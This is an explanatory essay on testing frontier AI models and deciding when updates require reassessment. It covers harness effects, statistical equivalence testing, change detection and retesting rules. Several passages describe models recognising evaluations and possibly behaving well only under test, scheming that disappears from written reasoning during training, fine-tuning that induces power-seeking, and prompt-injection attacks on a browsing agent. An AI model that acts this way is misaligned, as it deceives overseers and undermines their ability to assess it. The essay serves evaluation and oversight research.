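A harness is the scaffold that runs a model on a benchmark. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals players must work out by trial and error. Humans can solve all of the games, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players.

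ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives results for two harnesses. The weights and the games were the same, and the difference was in what the model could remember:

- The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write down.
- The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations.

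| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

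Reasoning effort greatly affected Astra's scores on the Standard harness but hardly changed them on the Provider Adapter. Astra did better on the Provider Adapter with no extra reasoning than on the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. On the runs that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter also used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times faster.

OpenAI had found the cause two months earlier, while investigating low scores for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, the score on the public games rose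 from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about one-sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize ran the Astra comparison itself and now publishes both kinds of result. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies' models. A safety team that wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous should use the higher score, because ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming tool Codex already keep reasoning and compact conversations. An outside tester with a generic harness would have measured a weaker configuration than the one customers were using.

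Comparing scores from the two harnesses also distorts the difference between versions. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage was among the reports that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

### ChatGPT agent and the biology threshold

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code in a terminal with limited network access, and connect to a user's files. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes it as a new model in the same family as the earlier o3. OpenAI treated the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Its earlier models were "on the cusp" of that level, and it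 reasoned that several seemingly minor increases in capability can together push a model over the threshold.

The card does not say how much of the latest increase came from new training and how much from new tools. Evidence from SecureBio, an outside organisation that tests biological risk, suggests it came mainly from the tools. The agent outperformed o3 on tasks that benefit from searching and combining many sources, but performed at roughly o3's level on tasks that gain little from this. It correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that depend on searching the literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. It failed on 15 hard virology questions, as o3 had. The agent was also better at finding accurate information in obscure publications, and could handle background, experimental design and protocols in a single request.

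This evidence is suggestive but limited. SecureBio picked the ten questions partly because o3 usually failed them, which favours any other model in the comparison. On OpenAI's own tests, browsing gave "some uplift" on hard-to-find practical knowledge, but the agent did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. *ChatGPT Agent*, a blog post by the creator of a website that analyses AI companies' safety claims, concludes that the agent performs similarly to o3. If so, OpenAI changed the classification because of a small gain on a score that was already near the threshold.

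Web access also makes scores harder to interpret, because a model may find the test answers online. OpenAI lowered an earlier result for o3 with browsing after removing more contaminated material. Copying an answer key is not evidence that a model is dangerous. Testers still cannot simply switch browsing off, because finding a protocol in an obscure paper may be strong evidence of danger.

The agent's configuration apparently changed while SecureBio was testing it. The agent had been searching and running code over many steps, but it began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and its scores on some questions fell below o3's. Anyone who used those results would have underestimated the model's capabilities.

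New tools can also weaken safeguards, because an agent that browses the web is exposed to prompt injections. When tested against attacks that tried to make it fetch and leak sensitive data, ChatGPT agent resisted 67% of the time, compared with 75% for an earlier browsing agent based on o3. A capability assessment wouldn't have revealed this weakness. OpenAI turned off the agent's memory at launch and restricted its network access to limit the damage from such attacks.

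### Does testing at the highest settings cover later changes?

The argument for testing once at the highest settings, as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires, is that if the best score under those settings is safely below the danger threshold, any weaker setting should be safe too. The company can then give users more reasoning or better tools later, up to the tested level, without repeating the capability tests.

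Testing at the strongest setting works well for showing that a model cannot do something, as long as the testers really found that setting. More effort does not always improve results. On the Standard harness, Astra did worse at low effort than with none. The best way to use a budget also varies. When McFadyen and colleagues split one large budget among ten shorter attempts, the average success rate on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse that way than in a single long attempt. Testers should therefore try both.

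A refusal rate measured at maximum reasoning effort may overstate how often a model refuses harmful requests at low effort, where it has less room to consider them. Developers therefore need to test behaviour at the settings people use.

The more serious problem is that later settings may exceed the highest one available at the time of the test. Outsiders build new scaffolds once they have access to a model. ARC Prize tried one with Astra that let the model write and run its own code, and the model built maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for individual games. ChatGPT agent's system card acknowledges that longer runs or different scaffolding could elicit more capability than its tests did.

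Token budgets also grow. AISI raised the limit on its narrow tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. On a test of rebuilding existing software from scratch, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not. When a company publishes a model's weights, users set the budget themselves.

Extra computation also gets cheaper. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* estimates that better algorithms increase effective compute about threefold a year and better hardware about 1.4-fold, which together make a tenfold increase every 1.6 years. If prices fall accordingly, the same money buys roughly twice as many tokens every six months. By AISI's rule that each doubling raises success by about the same amount, a model's score at a fixed price would keep rising without any new release, by about 5 points every six months in AISI's illustration.

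### Checking whether the curve has flattened

Testers can partly deal with this by checking whether more tokens still help. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget B with the score at half of it:

g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Here y is the success rate in percentage points, and g estimates how many points a tenfold larger budget would add if the recent trend continued. If a model scores 60% at 25 million tokens and 62% at 50 million, g is about 6.6 points, so the score has not levelled off. The researchers treat a g below 1 point as weak growth. By that standard, all ten models they checked on the narrow cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

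The cut-off is so strict that chance can easily decide which side of it a model falls on. A value of 1 means the second half of the budget added only 0.3 points, or about one success in 355 attempts. A flat curve can also come from a poor scaffold. A model that loses its earlier reasoning, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on the ARC harness, may gain little from a larger budget until that is fixed. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether a model has stopped reaching harder tasks, and on ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

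If a model tested with a good scaffold stops scoring higher as its reasoning budget grows, a later budget increase is unlikely to matter. If its scores are still rising, the developer needs either a wide margin below the capability threshold or a plan to test again when budgets grow.

### Ord's argument about training thresholds

Larger reasoning budgets also make it harder to regulate models based on the computation used to train them. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that running a model for longer can partly replace training a bigger one. He cites an estimate that 10 times more computation per task improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could use 10,000 times more computation per task and perform like one trained with 10²⁷. It would still fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵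 and California's of 10²⁶, which the larger model would exceed, because neither threshold counts the computation used to run a model.

A company could not afford a 10,000-fold increase in computation for every user, and Ord accepts that this limits the effect. A thief with stolen weights would face the same running costs, so theft is less attractive to anyone who wants to run a large service. But a person who wants help with one weapon needs only a few good answers, and could pay for a lot of computation on each.

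The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) reply, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, finds that inference scaling weakens the thresholds but does not break them. It estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times (10^1.4) as much compute to run the model. Three such cuts would require about 16,000 times as much, close to Ord's 10,000, so the two largely agree on how much extra compute is needed. MIRI objects that performance levelled off past a certain number of tokens in every release period it examined, and that models trained with more compute did better at any token budget. Reaching the highest performance therefore still requires a large training run.

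Ord grants much of this. He writes that current methods often hit plateaus and that regulators need not abandon the thresholds. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the original version, said that rapid growth in computation per task would make models with public weights less important, while the October version says "somewhat" less important. AISI's later results support Ord more strongly on cyberattack tasks, where most models were still improving at the largest budgets tested. They don't show that a cheaply trained model can catch up with the best ones, because the newest models gained the most from extra tokens.

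Cost remains the main limit on this kind of scaling. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* from February 2026, Ord says his doubts about it concern exploding costs. He would not be surprised if the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, kept rising partly because of higher spending per task. Similarly, AISI found in its own data that the trend in cyber time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper when it allowed 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million.

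Ord suggests that regulators could add a lower training threshold, such as 10²⁴ operations, for models post-trained for long reasoning, though he concedes that this would blur a clear line. They could also rely more on capability tests run with large reasoning budgets. He notes that the EU's AI Act would allow the second approach, because it lets the AI Office designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, but California's SB 53 would not.

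## How can testers tell whether two versions really differ?

Testers can show that two versions of a model are close enough only if they decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and run enough tasks to rule out a difference of that size. Many tests of dangerous capabilities have far too few tasks for this. Developers can also look for changes in a model's outputs or internal workings, but these methods are better at showing that something has changed than at showing whether the change matters.

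### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "the same"

Suppose an old version of a model solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks, and the new version solves 46 of another 100. The difference is 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −8 to +20. Because the interval includes zero, the difference is not statistically significant, but the result also fits a gain of 19 points. A developer eager to release could still present it as evidence that nothing changed.

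*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, warns that a non-significant result is consistent both with two equal methods and with too little data. It recommends an equivalence test:

1. Before running anything, choose a margin Δ, the largest difference that you would still call "the same".
2. Run both versions and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.
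3. Claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −Δ and +Δ.

With a margin of 10 points, the example fails the test because the interval reaches +20. The testers have shown neither a difference nor equivalence, so they need more tasks. Safety teams often care about only one direction. For a dangerous ability, the top of the interval must stay below +Δ, and for refusals of harmful requests, the bottom must stay above −Δ.

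Large tests create the opposite problem, because they make trivial differences statistically significant. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, compared models' scores in the two languages using an equivalence margin of 10 points. Four models had a significant gap, but none was larger than 4.8 points, so the researchers still counted the scores as equivalent. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), with more than 11,000 paired trials, reported the smallest margin its data could support, so readers who want a stricter margin can judge the result themselves.

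A developer could use the allowance for later improvement that it built into its safety margin to put a number on the "negligible margin of error" in the EU's Code of Practice.

### How many tasks it takes

If testers run the two versions on separate, independent tasks, the number of tasks that each version needs is roughly

n = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

The number of tasks needed per version is about 7.85 × 2p(1 − p)/δ², where p is the pass rate and δ is the difference to detect. The 7.85 comes from allowing a 5% total chance of a false alarm in either direction and requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With a pass rate near 40%, 2p(1 − p) is 0.48, so detecting a 10-point difference takes about 380 tasks per version, and detecting a 3-point difference takes about 4,200.

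Showing that two versions are equivalent takes slightly more tasks than detecting a difference. If the versions are truly the same, testers need about 410 tasks per version for an 80% chance of showing that they are within 10 points of each other, and about 4,600 for 3 points. These figures use a 90% confidence interval, which is standard for equivalence tests because it allows a 5% error on each side. Showing only that the new version is not better by more than the margin takes about 300 tasks per version for 10 points and 3,300 for 3 points.

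Testers need fewer tasks if they give both versions the same ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains that the same questions tend to be hard for different models, so comparing results question by question removes much of the noise. If the correlation between the two sets of results is ρ, the required number of tasks is multiplied by 1 − ρ. A correlation of 0.5 halves it, to about 190 tasks for detecting a 10-point difference and 2,100 for a 3-point one. The correlation between two versions of one model may well be higher.

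However, chance limits the correlation. A model that solves a task half the time may pass in one run and fail in the next, even if its weights are unchanged. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this randomness typically adds more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging repeated attempts reduces the noise a lot. In Miller's example with 198 questions, ten attempts per question instead of one cut the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

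Related questions also add less information than independent ones. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applies the same point to the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment, which remain only eight independent questions however many answers a tester collects.

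The table shows the smallest difference testers would detect 80% of the time with some test sets developers and researchers use. It assumes a 40% pass rate and one attempt per task, and the figures for the smallest sets are rough.

| Test set | Tasks | Separate tasks | Same tasks, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Cyber Range | 15 | 50 points | 35 points |
| CVE-Bench, as OpenAI ran it | 34 | 33 points | 24 points |
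| AISI's narrow cyber tasks | 71 | 23 points | 16 points |
| HumanEval, a programming test | 164 | 15 points | 11 points |
| AdvBench, a set of harmful requests | 520 | 9 points | 6 points |

On the 15 scenarios of the Cyber Range, GPT-5.3-Codex passed four more than GPT-5.2-Codex, a gap of 27 percentage points. A test with only 15 scenarios would often miss a real gap of that size. Repeated attempts make such tests more precise, but they don't make up for the small variety of tasks.

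A test with a 5% error rate will eventually pass a worse model if a developer runs it on enough updates. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) proposes "no-regression" verdicts that state a tolerance and a confidence level, and it spreads the permitted chance of error across the series of updates. Each verdict comes with a log that lets outsiders recompute it. Testers still need to compare each version with the same baseline version, or small losses within the tolerance can add up.

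### Behaviours too rare to see

Some failures are so rare that a test may never produce one. If a model misbehaves with probability q on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. For 3,000 trials, this chance falls to 5% when q is about 0.1%, so a tester who sees no failures can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.1% (roughly 3/n). At that rate, a product that handles a million relevant requests a day could still fail 1,000 times a day.

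Two versions of a model can both get through a test with no failures even when one fails far more often. Suppose an update raises the failure rate tenfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. In 3,000 trials, the old version has a 97% chance of no failures and the new one has a 74% chance, so the tester will probably see no failures from either. Exact statistical intervals do not solve this. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when a sample contains no harmful outputs, the standard exact method gives a lower bound of zero on the rate of harmful outputs, which is true of any model.

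Even when both versions fail occasionally, testers need large samples to tell small failure rates apart. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures how much a clean result should change a tester's mind. If a tester thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.05%, 520 harmless answers lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%. For a rate of 1%, 299 harmless answers are enough to keep the chance of wrongly certifying the model below 5%. Benchmarks of ordinary size are therefore nearly useless for very rare failures, though they work for common ones.

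More skilful testing can help more than a longer list of prompts. In Kaur's illustration, one failed attempt by an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones provides as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed prompts do at a harm rate of 0.1%. A campaign that succeeds equally often against both kinds provides no evidence, however high its success rate. Testers can also extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely individual prompts are to draw out a behaviour and uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast rare cases. Such a forecast depends on the pattern continuing beyond the prompts already tried.

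### Testing whether the outputs come from the same model

A tester can also skip the scores and ask whether two services produce the same distribution of text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test of this kind, which works without access to the weights. They sent 25 prompts to a trusted copy of a model and to an endpoint, meaning an address at which a company serves it, and collected about ten answers per prompt from each. The test has three steps:

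1. Measure how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions where they have the same token.
2. Add the average similarity within the trusted answers to the average within the endpoint's answers, then subtract twice the average similarity between the two groups.
3. Compare the result with what chance alone would produce, for example by shuffling the answers between the groups many times.

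If answers within each group match at 20 positions on average and answers from different groups match at 15, the result is 20 + 20 − 2 × 15 = 10. Two identical models would give a value near zero.

In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantization and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as AI-written). It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

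Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, accepting either 16-bit or 32-bit weights as correct. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, some by more than a completely different model would have. But the size of the difference was only moderately related to the change in programming accuracy, so a failed test does not show that a model has become better or worse at anything.

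### Cheaper ways to notice a change

Newer methods cost little enough to run every hour. Some companies return the log probabilities of a model's most likely next tokens along with its answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x", asked for one token and compared the average log probabilities over time. In tests on small open models, this method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues.

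The team monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. None of the companies it contacted explained a change. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new server software, and it needs probabilities that only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on one large listing site returned. It also had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which changed the weights far less than ordinary fine-tuning. This is a serious safety gap because even rank-one LoRA updates have made models broadly misaligned.

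Other methods work from the text alone:

- **Border inputs.** Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, looked for prompts on which two tokens almost tie for first place. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie and visibly change the answers. This cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.
- **Knowledge fingerprints.** Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, asked about facts at the edge of what a model knows, where its mistakes are repeatable. They detected all 155 of the commercially relevant model swaps that they tried, with no false alarms on 16 unchanged controls, and flagged 7 of 28 endpoints in the field.
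- **Allowing for honest variation.** Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that accepts the many legitimate ways of serving a model. It kept false alarms within its limit on all 26 honest endpoints, and could detect a host that sent 10% of requests to another model.

A developer or regulator could run these tests first, then run the slower tests of ability and behaviour if a difference appears. If none appears, the old results probably still apply to the configuration tested, but only as far as the method can detect the kind of change in question.

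Testers also need a known version to compare against, and outsiders often lack one. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine companies that serve their own models and found none that let outsiders trace a published safety evaluation to the exact version behind its API. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) argues that without stable version names, auditors must either repeat their audits on a fixed schedule or assume that any interaction may be with an uncertified system.

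### Comparing the models from the inside

People with access to the weights can compare what happens inside the two versions, a method researchers call model diffing. This can reveal changes that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's researchers used such a comparison to find the "toxic persona" in misaligned copies of GPT-4o.

One tool is a crosscoder, which learns a single dictionary of features from the activations of both models. If only one model uses a feature strongly, that feature marks a difference between them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the tool to models with different designs. But *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to detect the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning causes, which testers are most likely to miss by other means.

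*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that two versions give to every possible next token and lists the tokens whose scores change most often. This can reveal what a model was fine-tuned for, even when the text is unrelated and the model's answers look the same. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler method, in which a language model describes how two versions differ. It did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders and usually gave more general descriptions.

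Testers can also measure how far an update moves a model along its persona vectors, the directions in its activations linked to traits such as honesty or power-seeking. Kaplan compared these measurements with behaviour in Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason before it answers. He fine-tuned copies on 6,000 medical questions each, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. He then tested whether the copies would seek more resources or power than their task needed, using 30 questions in six wordings each. The table shows the change in the share of aligned answers, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice.

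| Harmful share of training data | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off | Internal power-seeking reading, share of full shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 points | −15.0 points | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 points | −30.4 points | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 points | −36.1 points | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points | 100% |

The copy trained on 75% harmful answers would have passed an equivalence test with a margin of 3 points when reasoning was on, but with reasoning off it gave aligned answers 30 points less often. In a separate experiment, about 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change. An equivalence result therefore holds only for the reasoning setting the testers used, and a customer who switches reasoning off to save money may get a model that behaves quite differently.

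The internal reading detected what the ordinary test missed, but it also gave a false alarm. Training on correct advice alone moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful answers then did, without making the model's behaviour worse. To interpret a reading, testers need to compare it with one from a second copy trained on similar but harmless data. Readings also differed by up to about 20% of the full shift between two training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Kaplan tested only two models, both with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so it is not clear how much reasoning is hidden in larger ones.

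### When a model recognises the test

Some errors cancel out when testers compare two versions. Kaplan used another language model to judge the answers, and if that judge is too lenient, it is probably about as lenient with both versions. Errors that arise because a model notices it is being tested may not cancel out, because an update such as safety training can change how often that happens.

Kaplan looked for signs that test recognition had affected his own results. AI judges rated his questions 6 out of 7 for how test-like they were, but behaviour changed no more or less on the most test-like questions than on the others. In one condition, the model's reasoning mentioned testing on 75% of questions, and its behaviour did not change. He also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same after saying they are in a test.

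This evidence comes from models that had no particular reason to hide anything. A model that deliberately behaved well in tests could defeat any comparison based on its answers. Kaplan suggests drawing questions unpredictably from real use and taking readings from inside the model, but he did not test either defence against such a model. He also summarises work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. Adjusting activations requires access to the model's weights, which most outside testers do not have.

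## Which rule for retesting fits the evidence?

The evidence best supports reopening an assessment when a written condition of the safety argument fails. The company also needs to run short tests after every update, since otherwise it may not notice that a condition has failed. The alternatives are to retest after any change, after a set amount of training, after benchmark scores move, or after an update exceeds limits agreed in advance, and each has an advantage.

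### Five rules and the case for each

One possible rule is to retest the exact configuration that will be released. The developer freezes the weights, prompt, precision, tools and reasoning budget, tests that combination and releases only that. The developer then doesn't have to guess whether a change matters, and the results describe what users will get. OpenAI applied similar thinking to training in September, when it proposed a new safety argument before every frontier reinforcement learning run.

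The main objection to retesting is the burden. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a proposal for how US government agencies should handle changes to the AI they use, argues that requiring full administrative procedure for every minor adjustment would freeze deployment. A test of the final version can also miss faults that were visible earlier. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model may scheme more as training proceeds and then stop showing it in its written reasoning, so the released checkpoint appears not to scheme.

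**Retesting after a set amount of training compute** was a rule in Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's first policies, and the EU's Code of Practice lets companies use training compute to time lighter tests. Staff can schedule the tests before a training run begins, so they may find a dangerous ability partway through the run instead of at the end.

One possible rule is to **retest a model when its scores on short benchmarks change**. Google DeepMind's current framework works roughly this way, and so does the benchmark condition for "similarly safe" models in the Code. Short benchmarks take hours to run and measure an update's effect, whereas a compute figure measures only its size. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises wording like Google DeepMind's, because a company that waits until it notices a jump in ability may find the jump already too large for its safeguards.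 Running the benchmarks at every update answers part of this criticism.

One rule is to **retest when a stated condition fails**. The company writes out why the model is safe and lists what would break the argument, as the Code already requires. *Safety cases for frontier AI* gives the best reason for this rule: a written argument makes it easier to see how a change in one piece of evidence affects the conclusion. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* applies the same idea to updates. After a change, the company rechecks only the links in the evidence whose object, conditions or assumptions the change alters. A new system prompt, for example, means rechecking the refusal results but not a sound capability result from the helpful-only model. The company has to keep the argument up to date, and it can list only the conditions it thinks of.

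**Approve a range of changes in advance.** At the full assessment, the company describes the updates it plans, tests the strongest of them and leaves a safety margin for the rest. The Code contains most of this rule. It requires a safety margin and a six-month outline of planned development, and testers must use tools that match those the company is planning or considering for the model. But it does not provide for the AI Office to approve the plan. The advantage is speed, because people settle the difficult questions before a release deadline or an emergency.

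### An invented release

Suppose a company fully assesses a model called Heron in March. The company argues that Heron cannot do serious harm through cyberattacks, because the helpful-only version completes 42% of a set of long hacking tasks and the danger threshold is 60%. The company allows 10 percentage points for ability that its testers missed, which leaves 8 points to spare. Heron does have dangerous knowledge of biology, so there the company relies on filters and on the model refusing 96% of harmful requests.

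The company then makes six changes before the release in May:

| Change | True effect |
|---|---|
| 3,000 more steps of reinforcement learning on programming | Hacking score rises by 6 points; total training compute rises by 2% |
| Safety patch for biology | Refusals rise to 99% in most categories of request but fall to 80% in one |
| 8-bit serving | No important effect |
| New system prompt asking for direct answers without lectures | Refusals fall by 4 points in every category |
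| Web tool | Hacking score rises by 5 points; attackers can hide instructions in web pages |
| Smaller sibling, distilled from Heron | Hacking score of 45%; refuses 85% of harmful biology requests |

If the two hacking gains add up, Heron now scores 53%. With the 10-point allowance, that is 63%, above the threshold. Neither gain alone would have invalidated the hacking argument, since the totals would have been 58% and 57%. The biology argument has also weakened, because Heron now refuses only 76% of requests in one category. These are true rates, which a real test could only estimate.

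Under the exact-configuration rule, the company assesses the final Heron and its sibling separately. This reveals the combined hacking gain and anything else its tests can detect. If the company had released the six changes one at a time and assessed each, the work would have taken 120 business days, nearly half a working year. Each repair would add another round of assessment.

A rule that requires retesting after a fourfold increase in compute would not apply here, because the extra training multiplies Heron's compute by only 1.02. A rule that requires tests after every thousand steps of reinforcement learning would apply to the training run, but to none of the other changes.

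Suppose the benchmark rule requires a full retest if the score on any short ability test rises by more than 3 points. The extra training raises the score on a short hacking test by 4 points, which should trigger the rule. But to detect a real gain of that size 80% of the time, the company needs about 1,200 questions, even if it gives both versions the same questions and their results correlate at 0.5. The benchmarks don't use the web tool or the new prompt, and they don't measure refusals, so the company will miss the other faults unless it happens to test the finished product in the full assessment.

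Suppose the company had followed the stated-condition rule and listed three conditions in March. Its argument would fail if any version completed half of the hacking tasks, if refusals fell below 95% in any category, or if Heron gained a tool that the testers had not used. The web tool meets the third condition as soon as someone plans to add it. Heron then completes 53% of the hacking tasks when retested with the tool, and short refusal tests detect the effects of the patch and the prompt.

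The sibling model needs its own safety argument. By Campos's reasoning, it could rely on Heron's results only if Heron were safe and both models had similar mitigations, and the sibling's refusal rate already casts doubt on whether those conditions hold. The conditions also don't cover hidden instructions in web pages, so checking them would miss that danger.

Under the last rule, the company knows in March that it plans a web tool and includes it in the tests. Heron scores 47%, which leaves only 3 points for later gains, and the extra training adds 6. The limit works only because the company applied it to test results. If it had approved "up to 5,000 steps of reinforcement learning" instead, the run would have passed. A fixed margin also gives the company a reason to test less thoroughly in March, since a lower score leaves more room for later updates.

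| Rule | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact released configuration | Every harmful change that the tests cover, including combined effects | Faults visible only during training | Two full assessments of 20 business days or more; six if the changes ship separately |
| Fourfold training compute | Nothing | All five harmful changes | Almost none |
| Short ability benchmarks | The extra training | The patch, the prompt, the web tool and the sibling's refusals | Hours per update, with about 1,200 questions |
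| Stated conditions | The combined hacking gain, the patch and the prompt; the sibling if it has its own argument | Hidden instructions in web pages, and anything else that nobody listed | Upkeep of the argument, short tests for each update, partial retests |
| Range approved in advance | The extra training; the patch and the prompt if the limits cover refusals | Anything that a badly drawn limit allows; the sibling unless the plan includes it | A longer first assessment, then short checks |

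The example makes the stated-condition rule look somewhat better than it is, because the conditions happen to match most of the faults. Vaguely worded conditions would have caught far fewer. But the rule does fit the evidence that ability and behaviour respond differently to patches, prompts and compression, because written conditions let a company retest whichever of the two a change might affect. The short refusal tests should still run on the exact configuration that users will get, because they take little effort and behaviour depends on details such as the prompt.

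None of the rules works if the tests have too few tasks to detect the change. A set of 71 hacking tasks like AISI's could not reliably detect a difference of 3 or 8 points.

### Small changes that add up

Heron used up its margin in two steps. Over a longer series, each step can be too small to raise concern when tested alone. Suppose each monthly update adds 2 points to a model's hacking score, and the company's rule allows a gain of up to 3 points without a retest. If the company compares each version with the one before, all twelve updates pass and the score rises by 24 points in a year. If it compares each version with the last fully assessed one, the second update triggers a retest.

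Abilities and tendencies are likely to drift differently. Developers choose updates that raise ability, so the gains mostly add up. A tendency that nobody is trying to change may move in either direction. If each update randomly raises or lowers the refusal rate by 2 points, the typical distance from the starting point after twelve updates is 2 × √12, or about 7 points. That is less than the 24 points that would result if every shift went the same way, but it is enough to matter, and nobody can predict its direction.

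Some tendencies do change steadily. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which how often the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20% during training meant to improve its abilities. This kind of change can also make later behavioural tests less reliable.

Comparing every version with a fixed baseline catches small changes that add up, but the baseline becomes outdated as testers find better scaffolds, test questions leak into training data, and attackers learn new methods. If a company measured 42% in March and 50% in December with better tools, it can't tell how much of the gain came from the model. To find out, it would have to retest the March version with the December tools, which means keeping the old weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent reviews of AI companies, uses the term "shelf life" for the period in which an assessment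 remains valid. It argues that outsiders need continuous information about significant changes to judge when that period has ended.

### Does a safe reference model prevent drift?

A safe reference model normally needs a full assessment, which prevents the simplest kind of chain. But once a later, more capable version has passed a full assessment, it can become the reference for the next ones.

The limit on drift then comes from Measure 4.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which requires companies to define measurable risk tiers for the main risks, including at least one that the model has not reached. Successive references can move up to the edge of the next tier, but a sound assessment should show when one crosses into that tier. How much drift the Code permits therefore depends on how far apart the company places its tiers.

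The benchmark condition can also become less informative as models improve. If the reference model already scores 97% on a test, every later version will match it "within a negligible margin of error", even one that is much better at harder tasks. The Code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks, so a company should replace such a test, but it then has to run the reference model on the new one too.

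The conditions for reference models determine who gets exemptions, such as the one from outside evaluation. The larger gap is in Measure 7.6, which determines when an ordinary update to a model requires a new assessment. It does not specify the starting point for judging whether capabilities or propensities "have changed or will change materially". A company could compare each update only with the previous version and find no material change each time, even if the changes added up to a material one.

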